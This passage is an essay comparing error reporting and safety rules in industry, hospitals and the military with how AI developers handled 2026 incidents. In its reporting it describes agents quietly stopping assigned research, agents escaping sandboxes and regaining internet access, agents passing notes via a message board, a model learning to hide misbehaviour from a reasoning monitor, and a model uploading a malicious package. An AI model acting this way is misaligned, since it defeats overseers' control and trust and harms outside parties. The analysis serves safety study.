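In a partly comparable case, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity even though its written rule was to halt development at that level. A severe consequence evidently doesn't always prevent a company from deciding that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI may have found the decision easier because it read its rule as allowing a partial pause.

The November declaration also tests whether the roadmap can drive safety work as the old promise did. Anthropic had thought automated research plausible "as soon as early 2027" and expected to have finished most of its roadmap goals by then, but the threshold came first. Its goal of monitoring all critical development work is due in January 2027, and its list of security fixes is due in July. If the company meets those dates while releasing new models, that will support Karnofsky's argument. Records of whether Anthropic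 ever delayed a launch to meet a roadmap goal would be more informative, but it has not published any.

The most direct evidence that competition made it impossible for Anthropic to keep its promise would be the company restoring a binding one once its rivals agree to do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general pause, but he proposes legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself and announces voluntary steps in that direction. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever believed it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period despite serious harm to its own interests. The company's month-long freeze on changes to its training environments in April 2026 probably does not meet that condition.

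## What zero-incident goals do to the reporting of errors

A demanding target can bias how staff judge a new model, as Karnofsky described at Anthropic, and it can also affect what they say after something has gone wrong. If a company announces that it will have no incidents this year, anyone who reports a small mistake in January spoils the record for everybody, and a manager whose bonus depends on that record has a reason to call the mistake something else. Reports fall, and senior managers conclude that the goal is working. This can happen without outright lying. A nurse, for example, can decide that giving a dose an hour late was not really an error.

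Small errors are worth reporting because they may share a cause with a serious one and usually happen first. Suppose a fault produces ten harmless errors before it causes a serious accident. If staff report 30% of harmless errors, the company has a 97% chance of hearing about the fault in time. If they report 5%, the chance is 40%. A company can therefore manage when most harmless errors go unreported, but not when almost all do. It also has to act on the reports it gets, which OpenAI failed to do when its agents first escaped.

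A zero goal distorts the reporting of minor incidents the most, since a bruise is much easier to leave out than a death. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) suggests that this distortion helps explain why injury rates in many industries have stopped falling while companies with excellent records still have disasters. Companies use injury figures to decide bonuses, contracts and promotions, so people manipulate the figures. The most extreme method the review mentions is flying dead workers to the contractor's home country.

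One of its examples is the 2010 blowout at BP's Macondo oil well, which killed 11 people after six years supposedly free of incidents. But even an accurate injury record would have revealed little about the risk of a blowout, because a crew can be very good at preventing falls and still misread a pressure test. Macondo is therefore better evidence against trusting injury counts than evidence that zero-incident goals suppress reporting.

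In 2012, the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, found little direct research on incentives. According to Dekker and Pitzer, the experts it consulted thought that drug tests after accidents and rewards for low injury rates might discourage reporting.

### Finnish accidents and American airlines

A 1998 paper by Saloniemi and Oksanen found a correlation of −0.82 between incident rates and deaths in Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991. In their review, Dekker and Pitzer take this to mean that the fewer incidents a construction site reported, the higher its fatality rate.

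That interpretation is hard to believe because most building sites never have a death, so a comparison of sites would consist mainly of zeros and could hardly produce such a strong correlation. The number makes more sense if each data point is a year for a whole industry. Fifteen yearly points with a correlation of −0.82 would also match the significance level that Dekker and Pitzer report. If so, the finding is that years with fewer recorded accidents had more deaths, not that sites with clean records are more dangerous.

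Yearly deaths and recorded injuries can move in opposite directions without anyone hiding anything. If deaths fell during the period because machines and emergency medicine improved, while recorded injuries rose because more workers claimed compensation, the two would have a strong negative correlation. Deaths would correlate just as strongly with other figures that rose steadily over the same period, such as home computer sales.

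The business cycle could also have produced the pattern. In a boom, firms hire inexperienced people, who may have many minor accidents. In a slump, workers who fear for their jobs may keep quiet about minor injuries. That is real under-reporting, but caused by unemployment, not by a safety goal. Finland's Zero Accident Forum, a network of companies with zero goals, started only in 2003.

Finland is also a poor place to look for hidden injuries. An analyst at the Finnish workers' compensation centre says in Construction Industry RT's *In a coffee table discussion, Janne Sysi-Aho explains why statistics lie* (2024) that the country's insurance system records all occupational accidents, which is rare internationally. The records may have been worse in 1977, but workers who must file a claim to get paid have a good reason to report an injury.

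For their second statistic, Dekker and Pitzer cite a 2000 article by Barnett and Wang as showing that passengers run a higher risk of death on airlines that report fewer incidents. Fatal crashes are so rare that any such comparison mostly reflects luck. If ten equally safe airlines each had a 20% chance of a fatal crash over the years studied, on average two of them would crash and look far more dangerous than the rest, whatever their reporting habits. With only ten airlines, a correlation has to be above about 0.63 or below about -0.63 to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

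Even if the correlation is real, something other than reporting might explain it. Newer aircraft, for instance, may have equipment that detects more small faults. The figures are a good reason not to choose an airline by its incident count, but they do not show that reporting incidents prevents crashes.

### Injuries that never reach the log

Researchers can measure under-reporting more directly by comparing a company's records with another source. In 2008, Tahira Probst and colleagues checked the injury logs that 38 American construction contractors kept for the safety regulator against a separate record of injuries. They also surveyed workers about the safety climate, meaning how seriously the workers thought their employer took safety. Firms with a poor climate had left out 81% of the injuries they should have logged, compared with 47% at firms with a good climate.

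Those percentages can reverse a ranking. If a firm with a poor climate and a firm with a good one each had 100 injuries, the first would record 19 and the second 53. A client who chose the contractor with fewer recorded injuries would pick the firm with the poor climate and believe it was nearly three times as safe.

In 2010 Probst and Estrada asked 425 workers in five fairly dangerous industries about their own accidents. The workers recalled about two and a half unreported accidents for every one they had reported, though memory is unreliable and some of those accidents were probably too trivial to matter. Both studies show that employers who manage safety poorly hear about fewer injuries, but neither isolated the effect of a zero-incident goal, so they don't show how much such a goal would add to underreporting.

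### Nurses who reported more errors

Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of medication errors covered eight units in two American hospitals. Units whose nurses thought better of their manager had more detected errors, although she had expected nurses in well-led teams to make fewer errors. Detected error rates varied about tenfold between units.

Edmondson suspected that the well-led nurses were more willing to talk about errors but were not making more of them. She had a second researcher, who did not know the error rates or survey results, observe the units and interview staff. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by detected errors.

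Eight units is a tiny sample, and nobody knew how many errors the nurses had actually made. The units with good managers might have treated sicker patients, who need more drugs and so give nurses more chances to make mistakes. But the second researcher did not know the figures, so he could not have adjusted his judgments to fit them, which makes Edmondson's explanation much more convincing.

### Officers who reported full compliance

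*Lying to Ourselves* (2015), by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College, describes what happens when people must report perfection but cannot achieve it. An earlier Army study had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into the 256 days available each year, so a commander who used every day well could have completed at most 86% of it.

Commanders nevertheless reported full compliance. In group discussions, many officers first insisted that they were honest, then described signing off on training that their soldiers had not done, which they described in softer terms such as "checking the box". The superiors who passed these reports on had once been in the same position, so they had good reason to doubt them. Wong and Gerras recommended that the Army cut its demands and let leaders admit to less than 100% compliance.

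They did not estimate how many reports were false, and could not have done so from discussion groups. Their argument rests mostly on arithmetic, since somebody must have been misreporting if every unit claimed to have done 297 days of training in 256 days. An AI developer could check its own procedures the same way, by comparing the total hours its mandatory reviews should take with the hours its reviewers have. If the reviews need more hours than the reviewers have and the records show no gaps, some of the records are wrong.

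### Zero as a commitment

Defenders of zero goals reply that these problems arise when companies treat zero as a numerical target. Gerard Zwetsloot and colleagues, in *The case for research into the zero accident vision* (2013), treat it as a commitment. A committed company refuses to accept any accident as a normal part of doing business, so it wants to know about every accident and why it happened. It therefore treats an injury report as useful information, not as a failure by the person who made it.

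There is also a moral argument for a goal of zero, which Dekker and Pitzer's statistics do not address. A building firm that planned for two deaths a year would have a realistic target, but few people would want to work there or defend the target to the family of a worker who died.

The evidence that commitment works is limited. In 2017 Zwetsloot and other colleagues reported on 27 companies in seven European countries and found strong commitment and generally good communication about safety. But all the companies had already adopted the zero vision, and the study had no comparison group. Dekker and Pitzer cite a survey of 16,000 workers in various industries that found widespread cynicism about zero visions, which suggests that many employees do not understand them as their managers intend.

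In 2017, Fred Sherratt and Andrew Dainty compared deaths and serious injuries at large UK construction firms with and without zero policies. These outcomes are a sensible measure because they are hard to hide. People working under a zero policy appeared slightly more likely to suffer a fatal or life-changing accident, and Sherratt and Dainty asked whether this was a "zero paradox".

The numbers were small, and firms that take on the most dangerous projects may be the most likely to announce a zero policy. The comparison makes it doubtful that zero policies greatly reduce serious harm in British construction, but it is much weaker evidence that they cause such harm.

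Sherratt and Dainty could sort firms by their stated policy but not by whether managers meant it as a commitment or a target. The difference shows in how a firm responds when someone reports an injury from a broken ladder after 300 days without one. The policy is a commitment if managers thank that person and repair the ladder, and a target if they cancel the whole crew's bonus.

### Protected reporting and its limits

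Aviation tackled the same problem by making it safer for people to report their mistakes. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly made the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of it because the FAA could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Staff at the Aviation Safety Reporting System remove names before sharing what they learn. A pilot who broke a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation.

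The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years cannot use it to avoid a penalty. Without these limits, a reckless pilot could keep breaking rules and avoid penalties by filing a report after each flight.

Someone then has to decide which conduct is reckless, and people who know the outcome tend to judge the conduct by it. Mascini (2005), in *The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations*, proposed judging a violation by the risk the person took, regardless of the outcome. He studied a Dutch coke factory with about 270 permanent staff, spending a month with the shifts and later collecting 104 questionnaires and 69 interviews. In his view, a worker deserves blame for deliberately taking a risk when nothing prevented a safer choice.

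One mechanic in Mascini's study had to return to an oven near some gas pipes to grind two more bolts, and he left his fire extinguishers at another oven because he could not be bothered to carry them. By this standard, he deserves blame even if no fire started, but a worker who breaks a rule because conditions make it impossible to follow does not, even if there is an explosion.

An AI developer could apply the same standard. An engineer who turns off a filter by choosing the wrong setting should be able to report the mistake without fear of punishment. Reporting should not spare an engineer who knowingly turns the filter off to meet a launch date, though some leniency for admitting it would bring in reports that the company would otherwise miss.

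Anthropic has part of such a system. In March 2026 it published an updated policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework, which added reporting channels and let employees ask informally about possible violations. Asking informally is easier than accusing a colleague. But the promise of protection covers people who report breaches, while the aviation system's main achievement was protecting people who had committed them.

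### What Anthropic disclosed in August 2026

No AI developer appears to have announced a zero-incident goal, so the lessons from building sites and hospitals apply to them only by inference. The best public evidence of how frankly one of them can report its own errors is the section on "safety process failures" in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers events up to 15 July and a few later ones. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes much of it, and *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an engineer's commentary, describes how several of the failures were discovered.

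| What went wrong | Extent | How Anthropic noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude agents doing safety research stopped looking for new methods without telling anyone | Several agents, for three days | Someone thought progress was slow and read the agents' shared notebook |
| Automatic scoring took account of models' private reasoning during training | 0.2% to 5.1% of training episodes, depending on the model | Further analysis, after Anthropic believed it had removed almost all the causes |
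| An employee's agents ran unmonitored on computers with access to very sensitive resources | One known case | An agent deleted many other jobs |
| Training data included transcripts of a model faking its values | Probably every production model with knowledge from after December 2024 | Staff were investigating worrying behaviour in a new model |

No alarm designed for the purpose caught any of these first. In the last case, the filters that should have removed the transcripts had been misconfigured for several generations of models.

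*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* also describes a failure in the filter for biological-weapons requests. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filter did not run on conversations with contractors who gave feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people took part, in 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal tests had turned off both the filter and the log of suspicious conversations. For those eleven months, the log would have contained no warnings about these contractors, just as if all of them had behaved well.

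Anthropic later used a model to search the stored conversations, and people read 62 flagged as high-risk that did not come from authorised testers. They found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help. This is reassuring about the contractors, but Anthropic could check this only because it had kept the conversations.

These admissions are more serious than Anthropic's earlier ones. Besides the late testing round, Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had substituted different test tasks, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and not designed one set of tests around a required safety margin. Most of these were departures from the wording of a policy, whereas the 2026 list includes safeguards that did not work and training that may have made models harder to monitor.

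Karnofsky had predicted more honest reports once a finding of high risk no longer forced Anthropic to halt, and the timing is consistent with that prediction. But there may also have been more errors to report in 2026, when Anthropic had stronger models and many more agents at work. The summer's attacks had also made it riskier to stay silent. Outsiders cannot tell what the company omitted, and it removed one entry completely on grounds of public safety.

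Anthropic's disclosure drew both praise and criticism. Mowshowitz thought better of the company overall, provided it had not silently left out the worst. He also quotes Aaron Scher, who praised the disclosure but called the repeated training on the faked-values transcripts "not the kind of organizational competence that survives superintelligence". The disclosure also led to a headline in The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which a company that kept quiet would have avoided.

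The problem with leaked reasoning is quite similar to the problem with zero-incident goals. A model penalised for its written reasoning may learn to hide its misbehaviour, much as a crew with a bonus at stake may learn not to report a bruise. Claude Mythos Preview had the highest leakage rate, 5.1%, and was noticeably better at hiding misbehaviour from a monitor that could read its reasoning. Anthropic believes the leakage did substantial damage in this case. Mythos Preview was also far more capable than the model before it, which could partly explain why it was better at hiding misbehaviour.

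### Fines, lawsuits and the choice not to look

Incident-reporting laws are supposed to use fines to deter developers from hiding incidents. Suppose a Californian developer has an incident that outsiders have a one-in-five chance of discovering. The maximum fine for a violation is one million dollars, so the expected fine for hiding the incident is at most $200,000. A company preparing to sell shares could lose far more from one bad news story. The fine alone is therefore too small to make a large developer report an incident, and the fear that an employee will reveal a cover-up is probably a stronger motive.

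Fining a developer for breaking its own safety framework can discourage candour. An engineer who writes that a filter was off for eleven months may be supplying evidence of a violation, so a lawyer will want to edit the sentence. Lawsuits have the same effect. California sued OpenAI after the company had conceded that it might have responded earlier, and lawyers at other developers may conclude that they should disclose less in their next incident report.

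Immunity for companies would be a bad remedy because it would leave outside victims such as Hugging Face without compensation. Aviation rules protect pilots who report errors but leave the airline liable, and AI law could treat engineers and their companies the same way. California has copied a different part of the aviation system: it exempts incident reports from public-records requests and will publish anonymised totals from 2027.

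A duty to report also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents, since they can't report what they haven't noticed. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real systems only when it reviewed 141,006 old test runs after OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and found three incidents. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully answered whether there were others. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a much larger search found a fourth, and that all four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner.

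A company that had never searched would have reported none of them. Laws that punish late reporting will therefore work better if they also require developers to keep records and search them, because otherwise the easiest way for developers to comply is to know very little about their own errors.

### Why disclosure counts cannot rank developers

The number of incidents a developer discloses depends on how many it has, what share of them it notices, and what share of those it makes public. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents, notices 8 and discloses all 8. Another has 40, notices 10 and discloses 2. Someone comparing only the disclosures would think the second developer was safer, even though it had four times as many incidents.

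Public databases can make this worse. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents lists the publication of Anthropic's risk report as an incident or hazard, in the entry *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. A developer that published no such estimate would have one fewer entry in the database.

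A long list of reported errors doesn't prove honesty either, because a careless company with average candour would also produce one. NASA warns users of its aviation reports that voluntary submissions cannot show how often a problem occurs, and the same caution applies to reports from AI developers.

Disclosures are more informative when they include the evidence and the number of transcripts searched. "Four cases in 481 million transcripts" is more useful than "four cases", although readers would still need to know how many of those transcripts came from tests in which a break-in was possible. Anthropic also published the full transcript of its most worrying case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, but Anthropic concluded that its actions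 were consistent with knowing it was on the real internet. Readers can check that conclusion against the transcript.

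## When procedures improve safety decisions

Ordinary safety rules have done a lot of good, which is easy to overlook because researchers who write about safety procedures mostly study the ones that failed. In 1842 a train crashed and caught fire at Meudon in France, killing 55 passengers. Many could not get out because staff had locked the carriage doors after departure, and the railways then stopped locking them. When the Titanic sank in 1912, it had lifeboats for only about half the people aboard, and ships afterwards had to carry enough for everyone. Le Coze recalls both cases in the opening chapter of *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety* (2024), which he edited with Journé.

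Both disasters also involved a bad rule. Locking the doors was itself a procedure, and British law at the time required even fewer lifeboats than the Titanic carried. People replaced both rules with better ones, so ship's officers today don't have to argue for lifeboats before a voyage.

### Why not just use judgment

Le Coze argues that safety work slows production and raises costs, so companies will neglect it unless somebody imposes firm requirements. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins gives another reason for rules in *Risk-management and rule-compliance* (2011). He argues that managing risk, which means weighing how likely and how bad an accident would be, gives very little guidance to the person who must decide what to do on the spot. He wants companies to do the weighing in advance and turn the result into rules wherever they can.

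One of Hopkins's cases is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 contractors working in and around temporary trailers. *Consequence-Based Decision Making in a Risk-Based Regulated Regime* (Glavan and Palaneeswaran, 2015) describes how the trailers came to be there. A BP rule called for 350 feet (107 metres) between trailers and process equipment, but BP let a site's own risk assessment override it. The Texas City team started with the location it wanted, as little as 121 feet from the equipment that released the vapour, and then assessed whether the risk there was acceptable. The team did not know how to do that kind of analysis and concluded that the trailers could stay. Hopkins calls this confirmation bias.

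The 350-foot rule was not very good either. Modelling after the accident showed that a trailer at 340 feet would still have had badly bent walls and flying debris inside. But a crude distance chosen in advance would probably have protected the workers better than an assessment tailored to the site.

Commercial pressure strengthens the case for rules. Hopkins, quoted in *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018), says that BP's safety experts once had very little power and answered to commercial managers who tended to put production first. An expert in that position has to persuade a manager that a job is too dangerous, unless the expert can point to a rule that forbids it. Thiokol's engineers had no temperature rule to point to before the Challenger launch. NASA might have waived such a rule, but someone would have had to sign the waiver.

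A hypothetical example shows when a strict rule does better than judgment. Suppose a team asks 100 times a year to connect a test environment to the internet. Ninety of the requests are harmless, and ten would let a model escape. A strict rule stops all ten dangerous requests but needlessly refuses the 90 harmless ones. A calm and competent reviewer stops eight dangerous requests and needlessly refuses nine harmless ones. A reviewer under pressure to launch refuses no harmless requests but stops only four dangerous ones.

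If an escape is 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, the total harm is 90 under the rule, 49 with the calm reviewer and 120 with the pressured one. A company that can keep its reviewers calm should therefore let them decide. But if an escape is more than about 40 times as bad, the rule causes less harm than either reviewer.

Hopkins does not think rules are enough. In *Explaining "Safety Case"* (2012), he describes a dispute over $87 million in further fines that the US safety regulator proposed for BP in 2009. The regulator wanted existing pressure-relief valves at Texas City to meet an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a recommended practice and that existing valves at most American refineries did not meet it either. A company can nearly always argue that a precise rule does not cover its case. Hopkins therefore wants the law to add a general duty to reduce risk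 as far as is reasonably practicable, so that companies still have to think about dangers that no specific rule covers.

### One checklist, two results

Surgery provides the best-known test of a simple safety procedure. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They include the patient's identity, the surgical site, allergies, antibiotics and a count of the sponges. Team members also introduce themselves and discuss what might go wrong.

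*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals introduced a checklist, in places as different as Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same comparison in Ontario, where the province had required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist.

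| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 pilot sites | 101, nearly all that do surgery |
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Source of the figures | Trained staff who followed each patient | Administrative records |

Deaths fell by almost half in the eight hospitals, while the small fall in Ontario could easily be due to chance. The Ontario sample was large enough to rule out an effect as big as the earlier one. At best, the checklist there cut the odds of death by about 20%.

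One possible reason is that surgeons and nurses in Ontario did not really use the checklist. After June 2010 the province's hospitals never reported compliance below 98%. Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted these figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. The eight-hospital study supports that doubt, because teams there completed all six measured safety steps for only 57% of patients, even with a full-time data collector at each hospital. Ontario hospitals also had to publish their compliance figures, which gave them the same reason to exaggerate as a building firm with a zero-injury target.

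Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist for 39% of operations, and only those patients had lower odds of death. That comparison probably overstates how much the checklist helps, because staff may skip it when a patient is close to dying.

The eight hospitals also introduced the checklist differently from Ontario's. Each had a local leader and management support. The researchers told the leaders where their hospital was weak, and the hospitals adjusted the checklist to fit how they worked. Ontario did not require formal team training. Nearly all of its hospitals ran some kind of special programme, but most used a standard national version of the checklist. Apart from the eight-hospital study, the research that found large benefits combined checklists with extensive team training or with a system covering the whole hospital stay.

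Ontario also had less room to improve. About 61% of its operations were day cases, and a fifth were eye operations. At one of the eight hospitals, in a poorer country, complications fell from 21.4% of patients to 5.5%, while the share who correctly received antibiotics rose from 30% to 96%. In the four hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, or from about 18 deaths to 11, which could be due to chance. Ontario's result looks much less surprising when compared with those four hospitals than with all eight.

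The eight-hospital study may also have overstated the benefit, since it had no comparison group and the staff knew about the project. At one hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though teams completed all six measured steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced. The new team briefings, which nobody could measure, might account for this. Staff might also have been more careful because they knew about the study, although Haynes and colleagues found that the presence of an observer in the room did not affect the overall result.

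Ontario's records may have missed complications. They list wound infections in 0.6% of patients, compared with 6.2% in the eight hospitals before the checklist, and a difference that large is hard to explain by Ontario's patients being healthier. But deaths are rarely left out of records, and deaths in Ontario did not fall much either.

Most likely, the checklist helps teams that adopt it to fix known weaknesses, and ordering every hospital to report that it uses the checklist achieves little. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this.

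### Inspectors in California

Ontario's hospitals reported on themselves, but California's workplace safety regulator sent inspectors to firms in dangerous industries, choosing some of them at random from 1996 to 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these randomly chosen firms with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not chosen.

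Levine (2012) told Congress that injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The improvement seemed to last at least five years. The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the firms' own injury logs. This was wise because inspectors often tell firms to keep better logs, which can make a firm look more dangerous just after a visit.

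Only the regulator's choice of firms was random in the study, which Levine called a randomised trial. The researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw but not picked, so they had to find their own comparison group, and inspectors had some freedom to skip a firm. The US Department of Labor's review therefore rates the study's causal evidence as moderate. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a real effect likely.

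The inspections did not noticeably harm the firms. Slightly fewer inspected firms closed than firms in the comparison group, and employment and payroll showed no clear decline. The estimate for sales was less precise and was consistent with a fall of about 8%.

Levine argues that the rules must be reasonably good on average, because enforcing useless and expensive rules would have hurt the firms without preventing injuries. This is persuasive for the rules that inspectors got firms to follow. But an inspector also gives advice and reminds managers that accidents happen, and either could have prevented injuries without any rule. The study also covers small firms and common injuries, whose causes safety inspectors have known for decades, so it provides no evidence about rules for accidents that have never happened.

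### Help with the work, or control over the worker

The hospitals in both checklist studies had very similar lists, so a procedure's wording alone does not determine whether it will help. In a 1996 article, Paul Adler and Bryan Borys distinguished enabling procedures, which help people do their work and deal with problems, from coercive ones, which make reluctant people comply.

"Two Types of Bureaucracy: Enabling and Coercive" (Adler and Borys, 1996) takes its criteria for enabling procedures from the design of machines. The user of a good machine can repair small faults, see how it works, understand how it fits into the wider process, and adjust it for an unusual job. A checklist for testing AI models would be enabling if testers could get an outdated item changed, knew why each item was there and who would use the answers, and could skip an item after recording a reason.

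Letting staff skip items in a procedure works as long as they want the same thing as the company. A tester who badly wants the model to launch can misuse that freedom, and then a coercive rule would be safer. Adler and Borys described how good procedures differ from bad ones but did not test which kind prevents more accidents.

Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, similarly distinguishes two ways of applying procedures. Some organisations treat a procedure as the safest known way to do a job, so they teach it and punish departures from it. Others treat it as a resource and expect skilled people to judge when to follow it and when to adapt it. Dekker prefers the second approach. He points out that people depart from procedures about as often before safe outcomes as before accidents, so a violation found after an accident did not necessarily cause it.

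Dekker's main example is the Swissair flight that crashed near Halifax in 1998, killing all 229 people aboard. After the pilots smelled smoke, the co-pilot wanted to descend fast and suggested dumping fuel early. The captain insisted on following the checklists and delayed the decision about fuel. Dekker uses the case to show that people are in a double bind, because they get blamed for being rigid if they stick to a procedure that no longer fits and for breaking the rules if they improvise and fail. If an organisation demands stricter compliance, its staff will want more evidence before they adapt, and in a fire they may not have time to get it.

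The captain's caution probably did not cost any lives, which weakens the example. Canada's Transportation Safety Board reported in 2003 that the fire would have made a safe landing at Halifax impossible even if the pilots had headed straight there at the first smell. The pilots still faced a double bind, because neither could have known this at the time.

French safety specialists make the same contrast for whole organisations. *Sécurité réglée*, or rule-based safety, comes from careful design and following safe procedures. *Sécurité gérée*, or managed safety, comes from having experts on the spot who can handle events nobody planned for. A safe organisation needs both, but it is hard to decide which situations to handle with rules and which to leave to experts.

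### Aircraft carriers and laboratories

Some organisations seem to have solved this problem. US air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and US Navy aircraft carriers all do very dangerous work with few serious accidents, according to field research that Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described in 1991. In quiet periods, these organisations follow standard procedures and the normal chain of command. When the pace picks up, for example when many aircraft must land quickly, senior people defer to whoever knows the job best, even someone of low rank.

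La Porte and Consolini described authority on aircraft carriers moving to the expert while work is fast and still going well. In a true emergency, such as a fire on deck, the crew switches to roles that it has planned and rehearsed. People often summarise this less accurately, as authority moving to the expert in an emergency. Dekker overstates the case when he cites carriers as an example of safe work without any procedures at all. In his source, a 1987 article, Gene Rochlin and colleagues were discussing how crews learned to use new aircraft that did not yet have a manual.

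According to the same article, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck can and must stop flights if they see a danger, without asking a superior first. Nobody punishes the sailor for being wrong, and others decide when to resume flights.

These organisations are hard to copy, since a carrier crew trains constantly and has no product to launch before a competitor does. The researchers also chose organisations with good records, so they could not tell which of the same habits less safe organisations have too. Hopkins's 2007 critique of this research questioned how high reliability is defined and measured, according to Future Media Training's *Professor Andrew Hopkins' Working Papers*.

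University laboratories are closer in culture to an AI developer, because the researchers who do the dangerous work value their independence. In a 2011 study of the safety staff at an American research university, Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey found that laboratory practice never quite matches the safety rules. The most effective staff accepted this gap and worked to keep it small and harmless. They asked scientists open questions about how work was actually done, pieced together their answers, and found arrangements that served the purpose of the rule.

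For instance, suppose a safety officer keeps finding unlabelled bottles of chemical waste. The kind of officer Huising and Silbey admired would not just send a warning each time, but would ask why, discover that the labels are kept two floors away, and move the labels closer. The study covered one university and could not show that this approach reduced accidents in its laboratories.

Adapting a rule in this way differs from the normalization of deviance at NASA, where people also made reasonable adjustments one at a time. Here, the safety officer does not run the experiment, knows that practice has moved away from the rule, and can still insist on the rule when the difference becomes dangerous. Dekker similarly wants organisations to watch the gap between procedure and practice and find out why it exists before telling anyone to close it.

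### What an AI developer should fix in advance

Nobody has tested which of an AI developer's decisions work better under fixed rules. The evidence from other fields suggests five things to consider.

A company should first ask how well it understands the hazard. A rule is a decision someone made earlier, so it is limited by what that person knew. Surgeons know why a patient needs antibiotics before an operation, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how a model might behave if it were trying to deceive its developer.

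Procedures also work better when the hazard changes slowly. Operating theatres change slowly enough for a checklist to last for years, but a test of a model's abilities can be out of date within months, as OpenAI suspects is true of its biology questions. Rules about fast-changing hazards need an expiry date, so that they lapse unless someone decides to renew them.

Rules are most valuable when an error would be irreversible. If staff can spot and undo an error within a day, the company loses little by letting them use their own judgment, which will improve with practice.

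Who writes the rule also matters. The people who do the work know which steps are impractical, and the eight hospitals that adjusted their own checklists did well. But those people may also want the work to continue, so it would be sensible for testers to write the steps and for someone outside the launch team to set the limits. Hopkins would add a competent outside regulator, since he thinks safety cases work well only when one examines them. Such regulators need enough expertise to argue with the company's specialists as equals, and salaries that reflect that expertise.

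Finally, the company must decide who may depart from the rule. BP let the people who wanted the trailers nearby decide that the rule did not apply. The Navy lets anyone on deck stop work but restricts who can restart it. AI developers could copy this by allowing any employee to be more cautious than the rule requires, while making it hard to be less cautious. The company should review needless halts afterwards, without punishing the person who called them.

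A strict rule can still be achievable. The standard that led Anthropic's teams to work together on jailbreaks was demanding, but the teams could meet it.

### A sealed sandbox and a strange new ability

Two decisions from 2026 differ in whether they meet these conditions. One is whether a test environment is sealed well enough to begin a hacking test, and the other is what to do when a model shows an unexpected ability.

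| | Sealing a test environment | Judging a new ability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the hazard | Good: an agent with a way out can attack outsiders | Poor: nobody has seen what the ability leads to |
| Speed of change | The aim stays the same, though new ways out appear | Fast, with every new model |
| Can the company undo an error? | Not after an attack on somebody else | Unknown until somebody studies the ability |
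| Who should write the rule | Security engineers and testers | Managers set the deadline and temporary limits; specialists decide the rest |
| Who may depart from it | One named person outside the testing team, in writing | Anyone may pause the work; a named person may restart it |

A developer could require that no hacking test start until a program inside the test environment has tried every known way to reach the internet and failed. The program would try again every few minutes during the test, and reaching the internet even once would shut the test down. This rule needs no committee and adds no work for reviewers. A false alarm might waste an afternoon, but that is better than risking an escape that leads to another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

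A check of this kind should have caught the accidental internet connection behind Anthropic's incidents. It would work less well against agents that find a way out nobody has listed. After OpenAI imposed restrictions in July, its agents were back on the internet within days. The engineers would therefore have to add each new escape route to the program, and the company would still need monitoring in case they missed one. A rule that nothing inside can reach the internet will also last longer than a list of approved settings.

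OpenAI's agents showed an unexpected ability in May when they used a message board to pass notes to each other. A checklist written that spring would probably not have included this. A rule to stop at anything unusual would not have worked either, because capable models routinely do unusual things. Somebody had to look at the messages and work out what the agents could do together but not alone.

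The company can still specify in advance who must hear about a strange finding, how soon somebody must decide, and what the agents may not do in the meantime. OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule already works like this for its most serious alerts.

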